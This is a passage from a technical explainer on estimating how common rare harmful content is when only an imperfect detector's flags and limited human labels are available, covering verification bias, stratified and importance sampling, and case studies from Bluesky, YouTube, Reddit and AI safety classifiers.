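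ONS also gives two reasons to think that most of the positives were real. First, risk factors for infection predicted positive tests equally well in people with and without symptoms, which would be surprising if many of the symptom-free positives were errors. Second, the share of positives without symptoms did not rise when infections fell. If many positives had been false, that share should have risen, because false positives would have continued at the same rate while true positives declined, and most people with false positives would have had no symptoms.

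A company could run the second check on a detector. In the running example, if prevalence fell by half, false alarms would rise from 53% to 69% of flagged items. Any feature that is common in true cases and rare in false alarms should then become less common among flagged items.

Splitting the data into groups can tighten the limit on f. Funk and Flasche, in *LFD mass testing in English schools*, analysed 4.6 million rapid tests, of which 10,272 (0.22%) were positive. If f is the same everywhere, it cannot exceed the underlying share of tests that are positive in any week or type of school, so the groups with the lowest shares set the limit. Funk and Flasche conclude with 95% probability that specificity was above 99.93%, which means f was below 0.07%. At least 7,018 of the positives must then have been real infections. The lowest observed share can be low by chance, so their calculation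 includes the sampling error in each group.

The limit can also show that a false-positive rate measured in one setting is too high for another. In a separate study that Wolf and colleagues describe, 21 of 7,546 people with a negative PCR result (0.28%) had a positive rapid test. But only 0.23% of all rapid tests in schools were positive, so an f of 0.28% was too high there. Some of the 21 people may have had infections that PCR missed.

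In the running example the limit is less helpful, because it leaves the prevalence anywhere between zero and 0.21%. The limit is much more useful with a more specific detector and a pool that contains almost no harm. If the detector flags 100 of a million items from such a pool, f is at most about 0.012%, even allowing for sampling error. In a population where prevalence is 0.1%, the remaining uncertainty about f changes the corrected estimate by at most 14%. This method needs no labels, whereas showing that f is below 0.01% by the rule of three took 30,000 labeled negatives without a false alarm.

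### What flagged items do not reveal

Reviewers who label only flagged items cannot tell how many harmful items the detector missed. If an analyst built a confusion matrix from those labels without adjustment, both recall and the false-positive rate f would come out at 100%, because every labeled item was flagged. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. It occurs when a test's result influences who gets the definitive check, which distorts the measured accuracy. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

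*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a clinic that screens 500 people for cancer with a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers (91% recall) and correctly cleared 35 of 60 people without cancer (58% specificity).

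The standard correction, due to Begg and Greenes, scales each group back to its full size. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal scans. Recall falls to 67/117, or 57%, and specificity rises to 91%.

The corrected recall depends heavily on the five missed cancers. With two instead of five it would be 77%, with one 87%, and with none 100%. The false-positive rate changes much less, from 8.7% with five missed cancers to 7.7% with none, even though cancer is not rare in this example. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study had found no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

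The correction also requires that, within each group, the choice of which items to check is unrelated to whether they are harmful. Alonzo treats verification bias as a missing-data problem, in which methods differ in what they assume about why some people's disease status is missing. Reviewers can safely label flagged items at a higher rate than unflagged ones, but it isn't safe to label only the flagged items that users also complained about, because those are probably more harmful than the rest.

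### Paying for recall

One remedy is to audit a random sample of unflagged items. In the running example only one unflagged item in 10,000 is harmful, so the audit has to be large:

| Unflagged items labeled | Missed harms found | What this implies about recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | above 23% |
| 10,000 | 0 | above 75% |
| 30,000 | 3 | between 76% and 98% |

The first two rows use the rule of three, and the last uses an exact interval. An audit of 1,000 items would find no harmful items 90% of the time, and that result would be compatible with a detector that misses three-quarters of all harm.

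Recall can instead be measured on a separate set of known positives. As calculated earlier, if the detector flags 27 of 30 such items, recall is between 73% and 98%. So 30 known positives give about as much information about recall as 30,000 audited items, provided they resemble the harmful items in real traffic, which is hard to guarantee. Positives from user reports or keyword searches may be more blatant than the typical case, and positives from another detector will underrepresent whatever both detectors miss.

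With ample scanning, 200 flagged items and 30 known positives are enough to bring the combined error in f and r just under the 20% target. A company that does not trust its known positives can instead estimate prevalence by labeling samples of both flagged and unflagged items and averaging the harmful shares, weighted by group size. Under the variance formula, this takes a minimum of about 11,500 labels, including 1,000 for flagged items. Reviewers would then find only about one missed harm, so labeling 30,000 unflagged items is more realistic. That is still well below the 55,000 labels for PPI++ and the 96,000 for direct labeling, and it requires no assumption about recall. Choosing unflagged items by the detector's score can reduce the number of labels further.

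### When the correction adds nothing

If the pool is itself the population being measured, there is no need to calculate f at all. The share of items that are both flagged and harmful is Pq, and dividing by recall adds back the missed ones:

**π = Pq / r**

In the running example, 47.4% × 0.1899% / 0.9 is 0.1%. Putting the flagged-only estimate of f into the confusion-matrix correction gives exactly the same answer, because it rearranges the same numbers. The 107 labels give the same 20% margin with either method.

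The correction is useful when the company measures prevalence in another period or population. If prevalence doubles to 0.2%, the correction with the old f still gives the right answer, as in the earlier example. The short formula with the old precision gives only 0.147%, because precision has risen to 64%.

But reviewers could also label another 107 flagged items every month. That would take about 1,300 labels a year and protect the estimate against changes in f. *The Measurement Revolution* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review of AI measurement for economists, notes that without a random validation sample, conclusions rest on assumptions about how the model behaves in different settings. Carrying f forward relies on such an assumption, and so does carrying r forward, which both methods do unless reviewers repeat the audit.

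When people can read the new data, labeling a fresh sample of flagged items is usually better than using the correction. The correction is useful when they can't read it, for example because privacy rules forbid it or because the company kept the flag counts but deleted the text. It also helps when labeling a sample for every estimate would take too many labels. Daily estimates for 50 countries, at 107 labels per estimate, would take about two million labels a year.

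### Hiding the flag from reviewers

Reviewers who know that a detector flagged an item may lean toward calling it harmful, especially in borderline cases. That would raise the measured precision, lower the estimate of f and inflate the corrected prevalence. In the running example, if reviewers labeled a tenth of the false alarms harmful, the estimate of f would be 0.09% and the corrected prevalence 0.111%, which is 11% too high. Collecting more labels would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this bias.

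Medical studies guard against this by blinding. In *The Fast Track FIT study*, 5,040 patients with suspected bowel cancer took a stool test and then had a full evaluation, and neither they nor their clinicians knew the test result. Since everyone was evaluated whatever their result, the study could also measure sensitivity directly, and found it was 85.4%.

For a detector, the equivalent is to shuffle flagged and unflagged items into one queue and not tell reviewers which are which. Adding 107 unflagged items to the 107 flagged ones doubles the number of labels, but the total is still very small. Random conversations may be so obviously harmless that reviewers can tell they weren't flagged, so some of the unflagged items should be about the same subject as the harm. The items chosen by subject are not a random sample, so the team must leave them out when it estimates recall.

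### A two-group study of Bluesky

The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions, which allowed outsiders to measure both kinds of error. Its moderation service uses image classifiers for sexual and graphic content and relies more on human moderators for categories such as threats and rudeness. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 posts the service had labeled harmful and 1,000 random posts from the whole stream. Two of the researchers judged each post, and a third settled disagreements.

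They agreed with the service on 83.7% of the posts it had labeled, which is the reported precision. In the random set, they judged 27 posts harmful. The service had labeled six of those, for a reported recall of 0.222.

The precision figure needs reweighting before we can calculate a false-positive rate from it. Singh and colleagues sampled about 111 posts from each of nine categories, but pornography accounts for 71% of the labels in those categories and rudeness for 2%. All 111 sampled pornography labels were correct, compared with 51% of the sampled rudeness labels. Weighting each category by its share of the labels raises the overall precision to about 95%. The service labeled about 1% of all posts (11.9 million of 1.14 billion), so f is roughly 0.05%. Using the unweighted precision would make f more than three times as high.

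We learn much less about f from the random set. None of its 973 harmless posts had a label, so by the rule of three we can conclude only that f is below about 0.3%.

Recall is the less precise of the two published figures. The detector caught 6 of 27 harmful posts, which gives an exact interval of 9% to 42%. By chance, the random set contained only six labeled posts, when about ten would be typical. Combining the two groups makes better use of the data. Labeled harmful posts make up about 1.0% of the stream, and missed harms make up about another 2.1%, based on the 21 found among 994 unlabeled posts. Prevalence is therefore about 3.1% and recall about 32%. Uncertainty in the number of missed posts gives recall a range of roughly 24% to 43%.

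Recall also varied with the type of harm. The service caught six of the ten posts in categories that it mostly labels automatically and none of the 17 posts in other categories. Moderators usually see posts in those other categories only if someone reports them.

Several features of the study could bias these figures. Singh and colleagues do not mention hiding the service's labels from the people judging the posts. They could retrieve only about two-thirds of the labeled posts, and the missing ones may have differed from the rest. The judges also saw replies without the surrounding conversation, and agreed with the service on 71.5% of replies compared with 90.9% of other posts. Some of the posts counted as false alarms may therefore have been labeled correctly.

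In a second experiment, they searched 40 million posts for unlabeled images that closely resembled labeled ones. Of the 336 they found, 36 were harmful posts that the service had missed. That is about five times the rate among unlabeled posts in the random set, so a search like this collects known positives with less reviewing than random sampling. But it finds only missed posts that look like ones the service caught, and it can't be used to estimate how many others there are.

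## How much more does sampling by detector score save?

Most detectors can give each item a score, such as a classifier's probability or an AI judge's confidence rating. The yes-or-no flag only records whether that score passed a threshold. Items far above the threshold are usually harmful more often than items just over it, so a company that keeps the scores can focus its labeling on the score ranges where labels are most informative.

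### Splitting the flagged items

Suppose a second, higher threshold divides the flagged items in the running example into two groups, or strata. The high-score stratum makes up 0.08% of traffic, and 95% of it is harmful. The low-score stratum makes up 0.11% of traffic, and about 13% of it is harmful. Reviewers label a random sample from each stratum. The analyst then multiplies the fraction of false alarms in each sample by that stratum's share of traffic and adds the results.

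Write W for a stratum's share of traffic, S for the standard deviation of its labels and n for the number of labels it gets. If a share P of the stratum is harmful, S is √(P(1 − P)). It is largest when half the items are harmful, and zero when all the labels would be the same. The variance of the total is the sum of W²S²/n over the strata. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that one more label in a stratum reduces this sum by

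**W²S² / (n(n + 1))**

The best design makes these gains equal across strata, so n must be proportional to W × S. A stratum gets more labels if it is large or if its labels vary a lot. This rule is called Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman.

| Group | Share of traffic | Share harmful | S | W × S | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-score flags | 0.08% | 95% | 0.22 | 0.017% | 11 |
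| Low-score flags | 0.11% | 13% | 0.33 | 0.037% | 24 |

With this allocation, the total number of labels is (sum of the W × S values / permitted standard error)². To estimate prevalence to within 20%, the permitted standard error is 0.0092 percentage points, so the total is (0.0541/0.0092)², or about 35 labels, compared with 107 for a random sample of all the flagged items.

Nearly all of this saving comes from splitting the items into two groups, rather than from how the labels are allocated between them. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take 36 labels, and dividing the labels evenly would take 39. In a simple random sample of flags, the number from each group varies by chance. Stratifying removes this variation, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variance. If the score were uninformative, so that both groups were 47% harmful, the company would need 107 labels again.

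### Why 35 labels are too few

If reviewers label 11 items from the high-score group, there is a 57% chance that they find no false alarms. The textbook formula then treats the group's error as zero, but an exact interval for 11 harmful items out of 11 extends down to a precision of 72%. At that precision, false alarms in this group alone would add 0.023 percentage points to f, more than the 0.018 points that the target allows.

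*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) suggests at least 50 labels per stratum before relying on normal intervals. With two strata, that makes 100 labels, almost as many as the 107 for unstratified flags, but the margin would be about 13% instead of 20%. Even 50 labels from the high-score group would contain only two or three false alarms, so an exact method is still safer.

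### The YouTube method

Sampling by score can save far more when the goal is to measure prevalence directly, because most labels then go to unflagged items. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Yi Liu explains how Google uses this approach to measure how common rule-breaking videos are on YouTube. For policies that are rarely violated, a uniform sample often contains no violating videos.

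In importance sampling, reviewers see suspicious videos more often than they would in ordinary sampling, and the estimate gives those videos less weight to compensate. Let p be the probability of drawing a video in ordinary sampling (its share of views, if the company measures prevalence in views), and let a be its probability under the new design. Each violating video counts as p/a instead of 1, so a video that is ten times as likely to appear under the new design counts a tenth as much. This inverse-probability weighting keeps the estimate unbiased even if the scores are poor, provided that every violating video has some chance of selection.

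The best choice of a depends on g, the share of videos with a given score that break the rules. The part of the variance that the design can change is the sum of gp²/a over all videos. Increasing a for one video reduces this sum at the rate gp²/a², and since the probabilities must add to one, some other video's probability has to fall. At the optimum the rate is the same for every video, which gives

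**a ∝ p√g**

If one score implies four times the violation rate of another, videos with that score should be sampled at twice the rate. Sampling them at four times the rate would find more violations but leave too few labels for the low-scoring videos that make up most of the population.

Liu also recommends post-stratification, which divides the violations found in each score group by the number of videos reviewed there instead of the expected number. Like stratification, this removes the chance variation in group sizes. The best sampling rate is then proportional to √(g(1 − g)), which is again Neyman allocation. This rate peaks where half the videos are violations, whereas √g keeps rising with g.

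In the running example, the detector misses 100 harmful items per million. To apply both rules, suppose that 80 of those 100 are in the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged items. The table shows how each design would divide 1,000 labels.

| Group | Share of traffic | Share harmful | Uniform | √g rule, for prevalence | Neyman, for prevalence | Neyman, for f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-score flags | 0.08% | 95% | 1 | 120 | 30 | 322 |
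| Low-score flags | 0.11% | 13% | 1 | 60 | 62 | 678 |
| Near misses | 1.0% | 0.8% | 10 | 137 | 151 | 0 |
| Everything else | 98.8% | 0.002% | 988 | 683 | 757 | 0 |
| **Labels for a 20% margin** | | | 96,000 | 4,000 | 3,300 | 35 |

Sampling by detector score cuts the labels needed for a prevalence estimate from 96,000 to between 3,300 and 4,000, according to the variance formula. Google's own gains were smaller. Liu reports more than three times as many violating videos in the sample and an interval more than 30% narrower. Doubling a uniform sample would narrow the interval by about the same amount.

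### Practical problems with scores

The rule depends on g, which a classifier's score often estimates poorly. Developers commonly train classifiers on data with extra violations, which makes the scores too high. Google can instead estimate g from past reviews, by fitting a smooth curve or by grouping scores into buckets. If a bucket contains no past violations, its estimated g is zero and the rule would never sample from it again. Uploaders may also learn to make videos that score low, so Liu suggests relying more on recent data.

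Missing reviews can also bias the estimate. If reviewers handle the highest-scoring videos first, the unfinished reviews will mostly be of low-scoring ones. Post-stratification corrects for this if the unfinished reviews within each score group are a random subset. It doesn't remove the bias that arises when violations take longer to confirm than harmless videos with the same score, so Liu advises waiting until few reviews are missing.

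Liu prefers few strata, citing textbook advice to use no more than about six or seven and research that found little benefit beyond five to ten. Each stratum should be large enough to contain both violations and harmless videos. Broad strata also make it easier to combine data over time, because fewer videos change strata when engineers retrain the classifier.

### Designing the sample for f instead

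The √g rule is designed to estimate prevalence, so it favours scores that indicate harm. An estimate of f depends on items that are flagged but harmless. For these we replace g with the chance that an item is both, which is 1 − g for flagged items and zero for the rest. The best importance-sampling design is then

**a ∝ p√(1 − g) for flagged items, and zero for unflagged items**

Among flagged items, the rule for prevalence samples high-score flags at 2.7 times the rate of low-score flags, whereas the rule for f samples low-score flags at 4.2 times the rate of high-score flags, because most false alarms have low scores. Sampling by the rule for f takes about 54 labels with weights alone. Also using the known group sizes, with sampling rates proportional to √(g(1 − g)), reduces this to the 35 calculated above.

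*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) derives the best sampling probabilities for a broad family of performance measures. For f, its formula multiplies p√(1 − g) by 1 − f for flagged items and by f for unflagged ones. About 45% of the labels would go to unflagged items, because the method also estimates the harmless share of traffic, 1 − π. A rough guess at that share is enough, so reviewers can skip the unflagged items.

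A survey designed for prevalence also gives a good estimate of f. With 4,000 labels, the √g design includes about 700 flagged items, which is more than enough. A sample designed for f does not give a good estimate of prevalence, because it contains no unflagged items and therefore no missed harms.

### When one item dominates the estimate

Sampling in proportion to g itself, rather than its square root, would fill the sample with harmful items but could make the estimate far too high. In the running example, only 20 of 1,000 labels would go to "everything else", the group that makes up 98.8% of traffic. Each of those 20 items would stand for almost 5% of all traffic, so a single harmful one would add 4.9 percentage points to the estimate, when the true value is 0.1%.

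| Design, with 1,000 labels | Labels in "everything else" | Chance of finding a harmful item there | What one such item adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to g | 20 | 0.04% | 4.9 points |
| The same, with 20% uniform sampling | 214 | 0.4% | 0.46 points |
| √g rule | 683 | 1.4% | 0.14 points |
| Uniform | 988 | 2.0% | 0.10 points |

All four designs are unbiased, because larger jumps in the estimate are less likely. But nearly every survey using the first design would miss all of this group's harm and report a prevalence close to 0.098%.

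That would be a small error if the score were as good as assumed. But if 0.1% of "everything else" were harmful instead of 0.002%, perhaps because users had found a phrasing that the detector does not recognise, the true prevalence would be about 0.2%. In 98% of surveys, the first design would find none of the additional harm, and its estimate would stay at about 0.1%. The √g rule would find none of it in about half of surveys.

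The second row of the table uses defensive mixing, which Liu also recommends. The company draws a fraction λ of the sample uniformly and the rest by score. No item's weight can then exceed 1/λ, which is 5 when λ is 0.2. Liu suggests a λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found this problem in tests of how often fine-tuned language models fail. Where the sampling covered the failures least well, importance-sampling estimates were usually far below the directly counted rate, but they could be far above it when one of the rare failures appeared in the sample.

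Importance sampling with a badly matched score can be less efficient than ignoring the score. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compared designs for estimating a classifier's error rate. On a small breast-cancer data set, importance sampling was about 8% less efficient than random sampling, though that difference is close to the simulation noise. Combining strata with score-based sampling was 65% more efficient than random sampling. On Amazon's own data, where the classifier was wrong about 0.44% of the time, 500 labels chosen by the combined method gave the same precision as about 3,200 random ones. With 2,500 labels, importance sampling alone did about as well as the combined method.

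### Intervals for weighted samples

Score-based designs assign fewer labels to the low-scoring groups, where harmful items are already scarce. In one of Liu's simulations with 1,000 labels, some samples contained no violations in the low-risk group, and the standard errors from those samples were on average 40% too small. In another, with five strata resembling YouTube's data, normal intervals had poor coverage until the sample size reached about 100,000. Liu got the best results with a stratified version of the Wilson interval, though it was slightly wider than necessary.

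*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem with the bootstrap at Facebook. The company typically collected about 1,000 labels a day for each policy and could pool at most 30 days of labels before real changes became hard to see. The paper's simpler solution divides the scores into K buckets, usually five to ten, and adds 1/K of an imaginary violation and 1/K of an imaginary harmless item to each, so that a bucket without violations still contributes some uncertainty.

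The test used simulated labels with Facebook's real score distributions. For a policy with a prevalence of 0.03%, the new method's upper limits were reliable from about 20,000 labels, while the bootstrap's were usually too low. For a policy with a prevalence of 0.26%, the new method needed 50,000 labels and the bootstrap at least 100,000. The rarer harm needed fewer labels here, so the number needed depends on how the harm is spread across scores as well as on prevalence.

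The estimate of 3,300 labels for the running example has the same weakness. About 2,500 of them would come from "everything else", and a sample of that size would contain no harmful item 95% of the time. By the rule of three, 2,500 harmless labels show only that less than 0.12% of the group is harmful, so the group could still add more harm than the entire estimated prevalence. Showing that it adds less than 0.02 percentage points would take about 15,000 labels, all harmless. That is still far fewer than the 96,000 labels needed with uniform sampling, but the saving is much smaller than the variance formula suggests.

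### Measuring missed harm on Reddit

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) used stratified sampling to measure recall in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation, which they argue should mean precision and recall. To measure recall, they had to estimate how much harmful content remains visible, which takes many human labels with random sampling.

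The first simulation used 1.7 million news-site comments that people had already labeled for toxicity. A keyword filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones (its recall), and 4.1% of the comments it left up were toxic. The task was to estimate that 4.1% to within 20% of its true value, which would put the recall estimate between 28.9% and 37.9%.

A separate language model, RoBERTa, scored the remaining comments, and Wei and colleagues sorted them by score into eight equal-sized groups. They took 50 pilot labels from each group, added one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless one, and used the resulting counts to choose a Neyman allocation for the remaining labels.

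| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,247 |
| Strata from a simple word-based model | 1,242 |
| Strata from RoBERTa | 940 |
| RoBERTa with ideal groups and allocation | 353 |

The last row cannot be achieved in practice because it uses labels the company would not yet have. Better scores helped, but much of the possible saving depended on knowing where to draw the boundaries between groups and how to divide the labels among them. For rarer harms, larger pilots improved the results, but adding groups did not, because it left too few pilot labels in each group.

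They then estimated recall for personal attacks in six Reddit communities, using removed comments from December 2022. The scoring model was trained on data from a different community, r/changemyview.

| Community | Personal attacks among visible comments | Random labels | Stratified labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 1,401 | 1,033 | 26% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 2,142 | 1,425 | 33% |
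| r/wow | 4.25% | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 2,567 | 1,488 | 42% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 3,556 | 2,477 | 30% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7,591 | 5,027 | 33% |

Estimated recall ranged from 10% in r/politics to 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits, because Wei and colleagues had to assume that every removed comment was a personal attack.

The savings estimates are also rough because they come from only 400 labels per community. In r/legaladvice, the estimated rate of personal attacks is 1.5%, which would be six out of 400. The published interval is 1.25% to 1.75%, but an exact interval for six out of 400 is about 0.6% to 3.2%. Stratification could not narrow it nearly that much. The other five intervals also look about three to four times too narrow for 400 labels. Wei and colleagues repeated their simulation many times with known labels, so it is better evidence that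 the method works.

### Updating the sample as labels arrive

Neyman allocation depends on the spread of labels in each stratum, which the company doesn't know in advance. Adaptive methods estimate it during labeling and adjust the sampling to match.

*Online Stratified Sampling* (Bennett and Carvalho, 2010) describes an early version developed at Microsoft to measure the precision of classifiers that label web pages. Precision is also what a company needs when it estimates f from flagged items. Their patent application, *Online Stratified Sampling for Classifier Evaluation* (2011), describes a program that groups items by score and has people label a batch. The program then re-estimates the spread in each group, smoothing to prevent extreme values, and uses group size times spread to choose the next batch. It stops when the estimate has been precise enough twice in a row, which reduces the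 risk of stopping on a lucky result. On average, the method needed about 20% fewer labels for the same confidence interval.

Marchant and Rubinstein use adaptive importance sampling instead. After each batch, a statistical model updates the probability of each label across the score groups, and these probabilities determine the next sampling rates. A minimum rate keeps every relevant item eligible for selection. They tested the method on seven data sets, including one with 3,381 negatives for every positive, and mainly estimated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. With 2,000 labels, their method had the lowest error, or tied for the lowest, on five of the six data sets in their summary comparison. On the seventh data set, random sampling and proportional stratified sampling had at least ten times the squared error of the methods that sampled informative items more often. When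 the detector's scores were already accurate, adapting the sample improved the estimates little further.

Morikawa and colleagues give the most detailed account of adaptive Neyman allocation. Their algorithm, TS-Neyman, works as follows:

1. Label at least two items from each stratum.
2. For each stratum, draw a plausible value of the variance S² at random from a probability distribution based on the labels so far. The fewer the labels, the wider the distribution.
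3. Use that value to calculate the gain from one more label, W²S² / (n(n + 1)).
4. Label one random item from the stratum with the largest gain, update its distribution and return to step 2.
5. When the budget runs out, average the strata's results, weighted by size.

The random draw keeps the algorithm from dropping a stratum too early. Suppose 2% of a stratum's items are errors. Two pilot labels will agree 96% of the time, which makes the estimated variance zero. A greedy method relying on that estimate would not sample the stratum again. TS-Neyman will sometimes draw a larger variance and return to it.

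Morikawa and colleagues compared the methods with an ideal allocation based on the true variances. The first column of results comes from simulated strata with error rates of 2% to 35%. The second comes from a classifier's errors on real online comments, grouped by the classifier's confidence. Each figure is the method's squared error divided by the ideal allocation's, so 1 matches the ideal and 2 means twice the squared error.

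| Method | Simulated errors, 100 to 2,000 labels | Real comments, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99 to 1.14 | 1.08 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36 to 1.49 | 1.21 |
| Small pilot, then fixed allocation | 3.8 to 37.9 | 15.7 |
| Greedy updating | 4.7 to 78.8 | 33.6 |

On the real comments, the ideal allocation gave 703 of 2,000 labels to the least confident fifth, TS-Neyman gave it 695, and the greedy method gave it 1,506. Methods that relied on a tiny pilot did far worse than dividing the labels equally, and the gap grew with the budget. The larger pilots and imaginary labels that Wei and colleagues used protect against this failure.

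TS-Neyman assumes that each label arrives before the next choice, but review teams usually work in batches. Morikawa and colleagues note that delays, batches and very small pilots can affect early allocations. They also recommend a minimum number of labels per group, because a method that optimises one average may assign too few labels to small groups that matter for safety.

*Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) finds that two-stage adaptive sampling beats uniform allocation when the strata have different variances and the sample is large enough, but has little advantage when the variances are similar. In the running example, an adaptive method could save at most four labels when estimating f from the two groups of flagged items, since equal allocation needs 39 labels and the best possible design needs 35.

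### Choosing labels for prediction-powered inference

Several methods from 2026 apply the same idea to PPI, for which labels are most useful where the AI judge's errors vary most. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes collecting more human ratings for the types of item on which the judge predicts those ratings poorly. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) starts from a version of Neyman allocation for individual items, in which each item's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its contribution to the variance.

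Merad and colleagues tested two such designs on R-Judge, a public set of 568 conversations in which experts marked whether an AI assistant's behaviour was risky. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified about 65.5% of them as risky, while the experts marked about 52.5% as risky. One design divided 100 labels among five subject areas by Neyman allocation, and the other sampled more heavily where the judge reported low confidence. With these two designs and with PPI using uniform sampling, 100 labels were as informative as 143 to 157 ordinary ones. Stratifying by subject gave the narrowest intervals, so using the judge's confidence scores added no benefit.

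More than half of those conversations were risky, so the test provides little evidence about harms that affect one item in a thousand. PPI also adds little once the strata are based on the detector's score. If every item in a stratum has nearly the same score, the score can't be used to predict which of them are harmful.

When a harm is rare, adaptive sampling works least well in the group where a good allocation matters most. For the four groups in the running example, the variance formula gives about 25,000 labels if every group is sampled at the same rate, 8,000 with equal numbers per group and 3,300 with the ideal allocation. Reaching the ideal allocation requires knowing how often items in the "everything else" group are harmful. Reviewers would find a harmful item there only about once in 49,000 labels, and until they find one, the allocation depends mainly on what the designers assumed.

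## Which errors in the false-positive rate do more labels not fix?

The confidence intervals so far account only for sampling error in the false-positive rate f, which arises because chance decides which items end up in the validation set. More labels reduce sampling error, but they don't correct the error that arises when the labeled negatives differ from the harmless items in the population or when reviewers label items wrongly. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, decisions on ambiguous cases and changes in the mix of content move Pinterest's daily figures more than sampling error does.

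Suppose reviewers label 118,000 negatives from a source where the false-positive rate f is 0.10%, but the population's rate is 0.12%. The 95% interval for f then contains the population's rate only about 42% of the time. With four times as many labels, it contains that rate less than 1% of the time, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

In the running example, if f rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, the flag rate would rise from 0.190% to 0.210%. Correcting with the old f would then give a prevalence of 0.122%, which is 22% too high. An error of 0.02 percentage points in f is therefore enough to exceed the 20% margin.

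### Easy negatives and hard ones

A detector makes more mistakes on some kinds of harmless content than on others. The f used in the correction should be the average over all these kinds, weighted by how common each is in the population.

Test sets rarely have the same mix of prompts as real use. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety detector tested on five collections of benign prompts, mostly maths problems, programming exercises, science questions and general instructions. The detector wrongly flagged 0.04% of one language model's responses and 0.01% of another's, but few of the prompts were about anything close to a harmful subject.

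A detector's false-positive rate can be far higher on harmless content that resembles the harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's classifiers for stopping jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one benchmark and 26% of those in a harder one. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested an AI judge that looks for malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails. With one version of its prompt, the judge flagged 18.9% of all harmless items, but 40.6% of the harmless items from a general collection of instructions and 91.1% of the harmless emails.

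Google DeepMind keeps such rates separate when it tests detectors for cyberattack requests to its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) list four false-positive rates to minimise: for ordinary short prompts, for short "hard negatives", for hard negatives spread over several turns, and for long inputs from random traffic. They explain that harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending computer systems. Separate rates help developers find a detector's weaknesses, but estimating prevalence requires the average rate over real traffic.

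Suppose that 1% of harmless items in the running example are about the same subject as the harm, and that the detector flags 8% of those and 0.02% of the rest. The overall f is then 0.10%.

| Source of the labeled negatives | Share on the harm's subject | Measured f | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts only | 0% | 0.02% | 0.189% |
| Random traffic | 1% | 0.10% | 0.100% |
| Half ordinary, half hard | 50% | 4.01% | −4.4% |
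| Hard negatives only | 100% | 8% | −9.5% |

Measuring the false-positive rate on easy negatives nearly doubles the prevalence estimate, to 0.189%, while using hard negatives pushes it far below zero. The second error is easy to notice because prevalence can't be negative, but the first is easy to miss because 0.189% is plausible.

f can change while the detector stays the same. In the same example, if the share of harmless items on the harm's subject rises from 1% to 1.25%, f rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. A company that records each item's subject can correct for this without new labels by measuring f within each subject and reweighting to match the new mix of subjects. Lee and colleagues discuss a similar extension, in which a judge's error rates may depend on features such as an answer's length or style. But reweighting does not help if the detector starts making more mistakes within a subject.

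### Weighting by views

When prevalence is measured as a share of views, as at Pinterest, a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one view. The false-positive rate must then be weighted by views too.

Dobi and colleagues derive this by giving each post j its own number of views Cⱼ, recall rⱼ and false-positive rate fⱼ. Harmless posts contribute the sum of Cⱼfⱼ to the expected number of flagged views. Dividing that by all views on harmless posts gives

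**f̄ = Σ Cⱼfⱼ / Σ Cⱼ, summed over harmless posts**

The same average over harmful posts gives r̄. If π is the share of views that go to harmful posts, the flag-rate equation becomes q = r̄π + f̄(1 − π), so the correction works as before if analysts use these weighted rates.

Suppose 1% of harmless posts are popular and receive half of all harmless views. If the detector flags 0.18% of popular posts and 0.02% of the others, the false-positive rate weighted by views is 0.10%. A random sample of posts would give 0.022%, because it would contain so few popular posts. The corrected prevalence would then be 0.187% instead of 0.1%.

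Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the validation sample with the same probabilities as the main sample and applying the same weights. Sampling views instead of posts would also work.

Weighting by views can make f jump from day to day. If one harmless post receives 0.02% of all views and the detector flags it, that post alone raises f by 0.02 percentage points. A large validation set from the previous week would not include it.

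### When to relabel

Suppose the false-positive rate f has typically moved by 0.02 percentage points since reviewers labeled the validation set. Then even an infinitely large old set would estimate the current f no more accurately than about 25,000 new random negatives, or about 23 new flagged items.

How often to relabel depends on the labeling budget and on how fast f drifts. Suppose f changes at random each month, with a standard deviation of τ, so that after t months the variance of the total change is τ²t. A company can afford B negatives a month and saves them up to label a new validation set of BT items every T months. Over those T months, the average squared error in f is

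**f(1 − f) / (BT) + τ²T/2**

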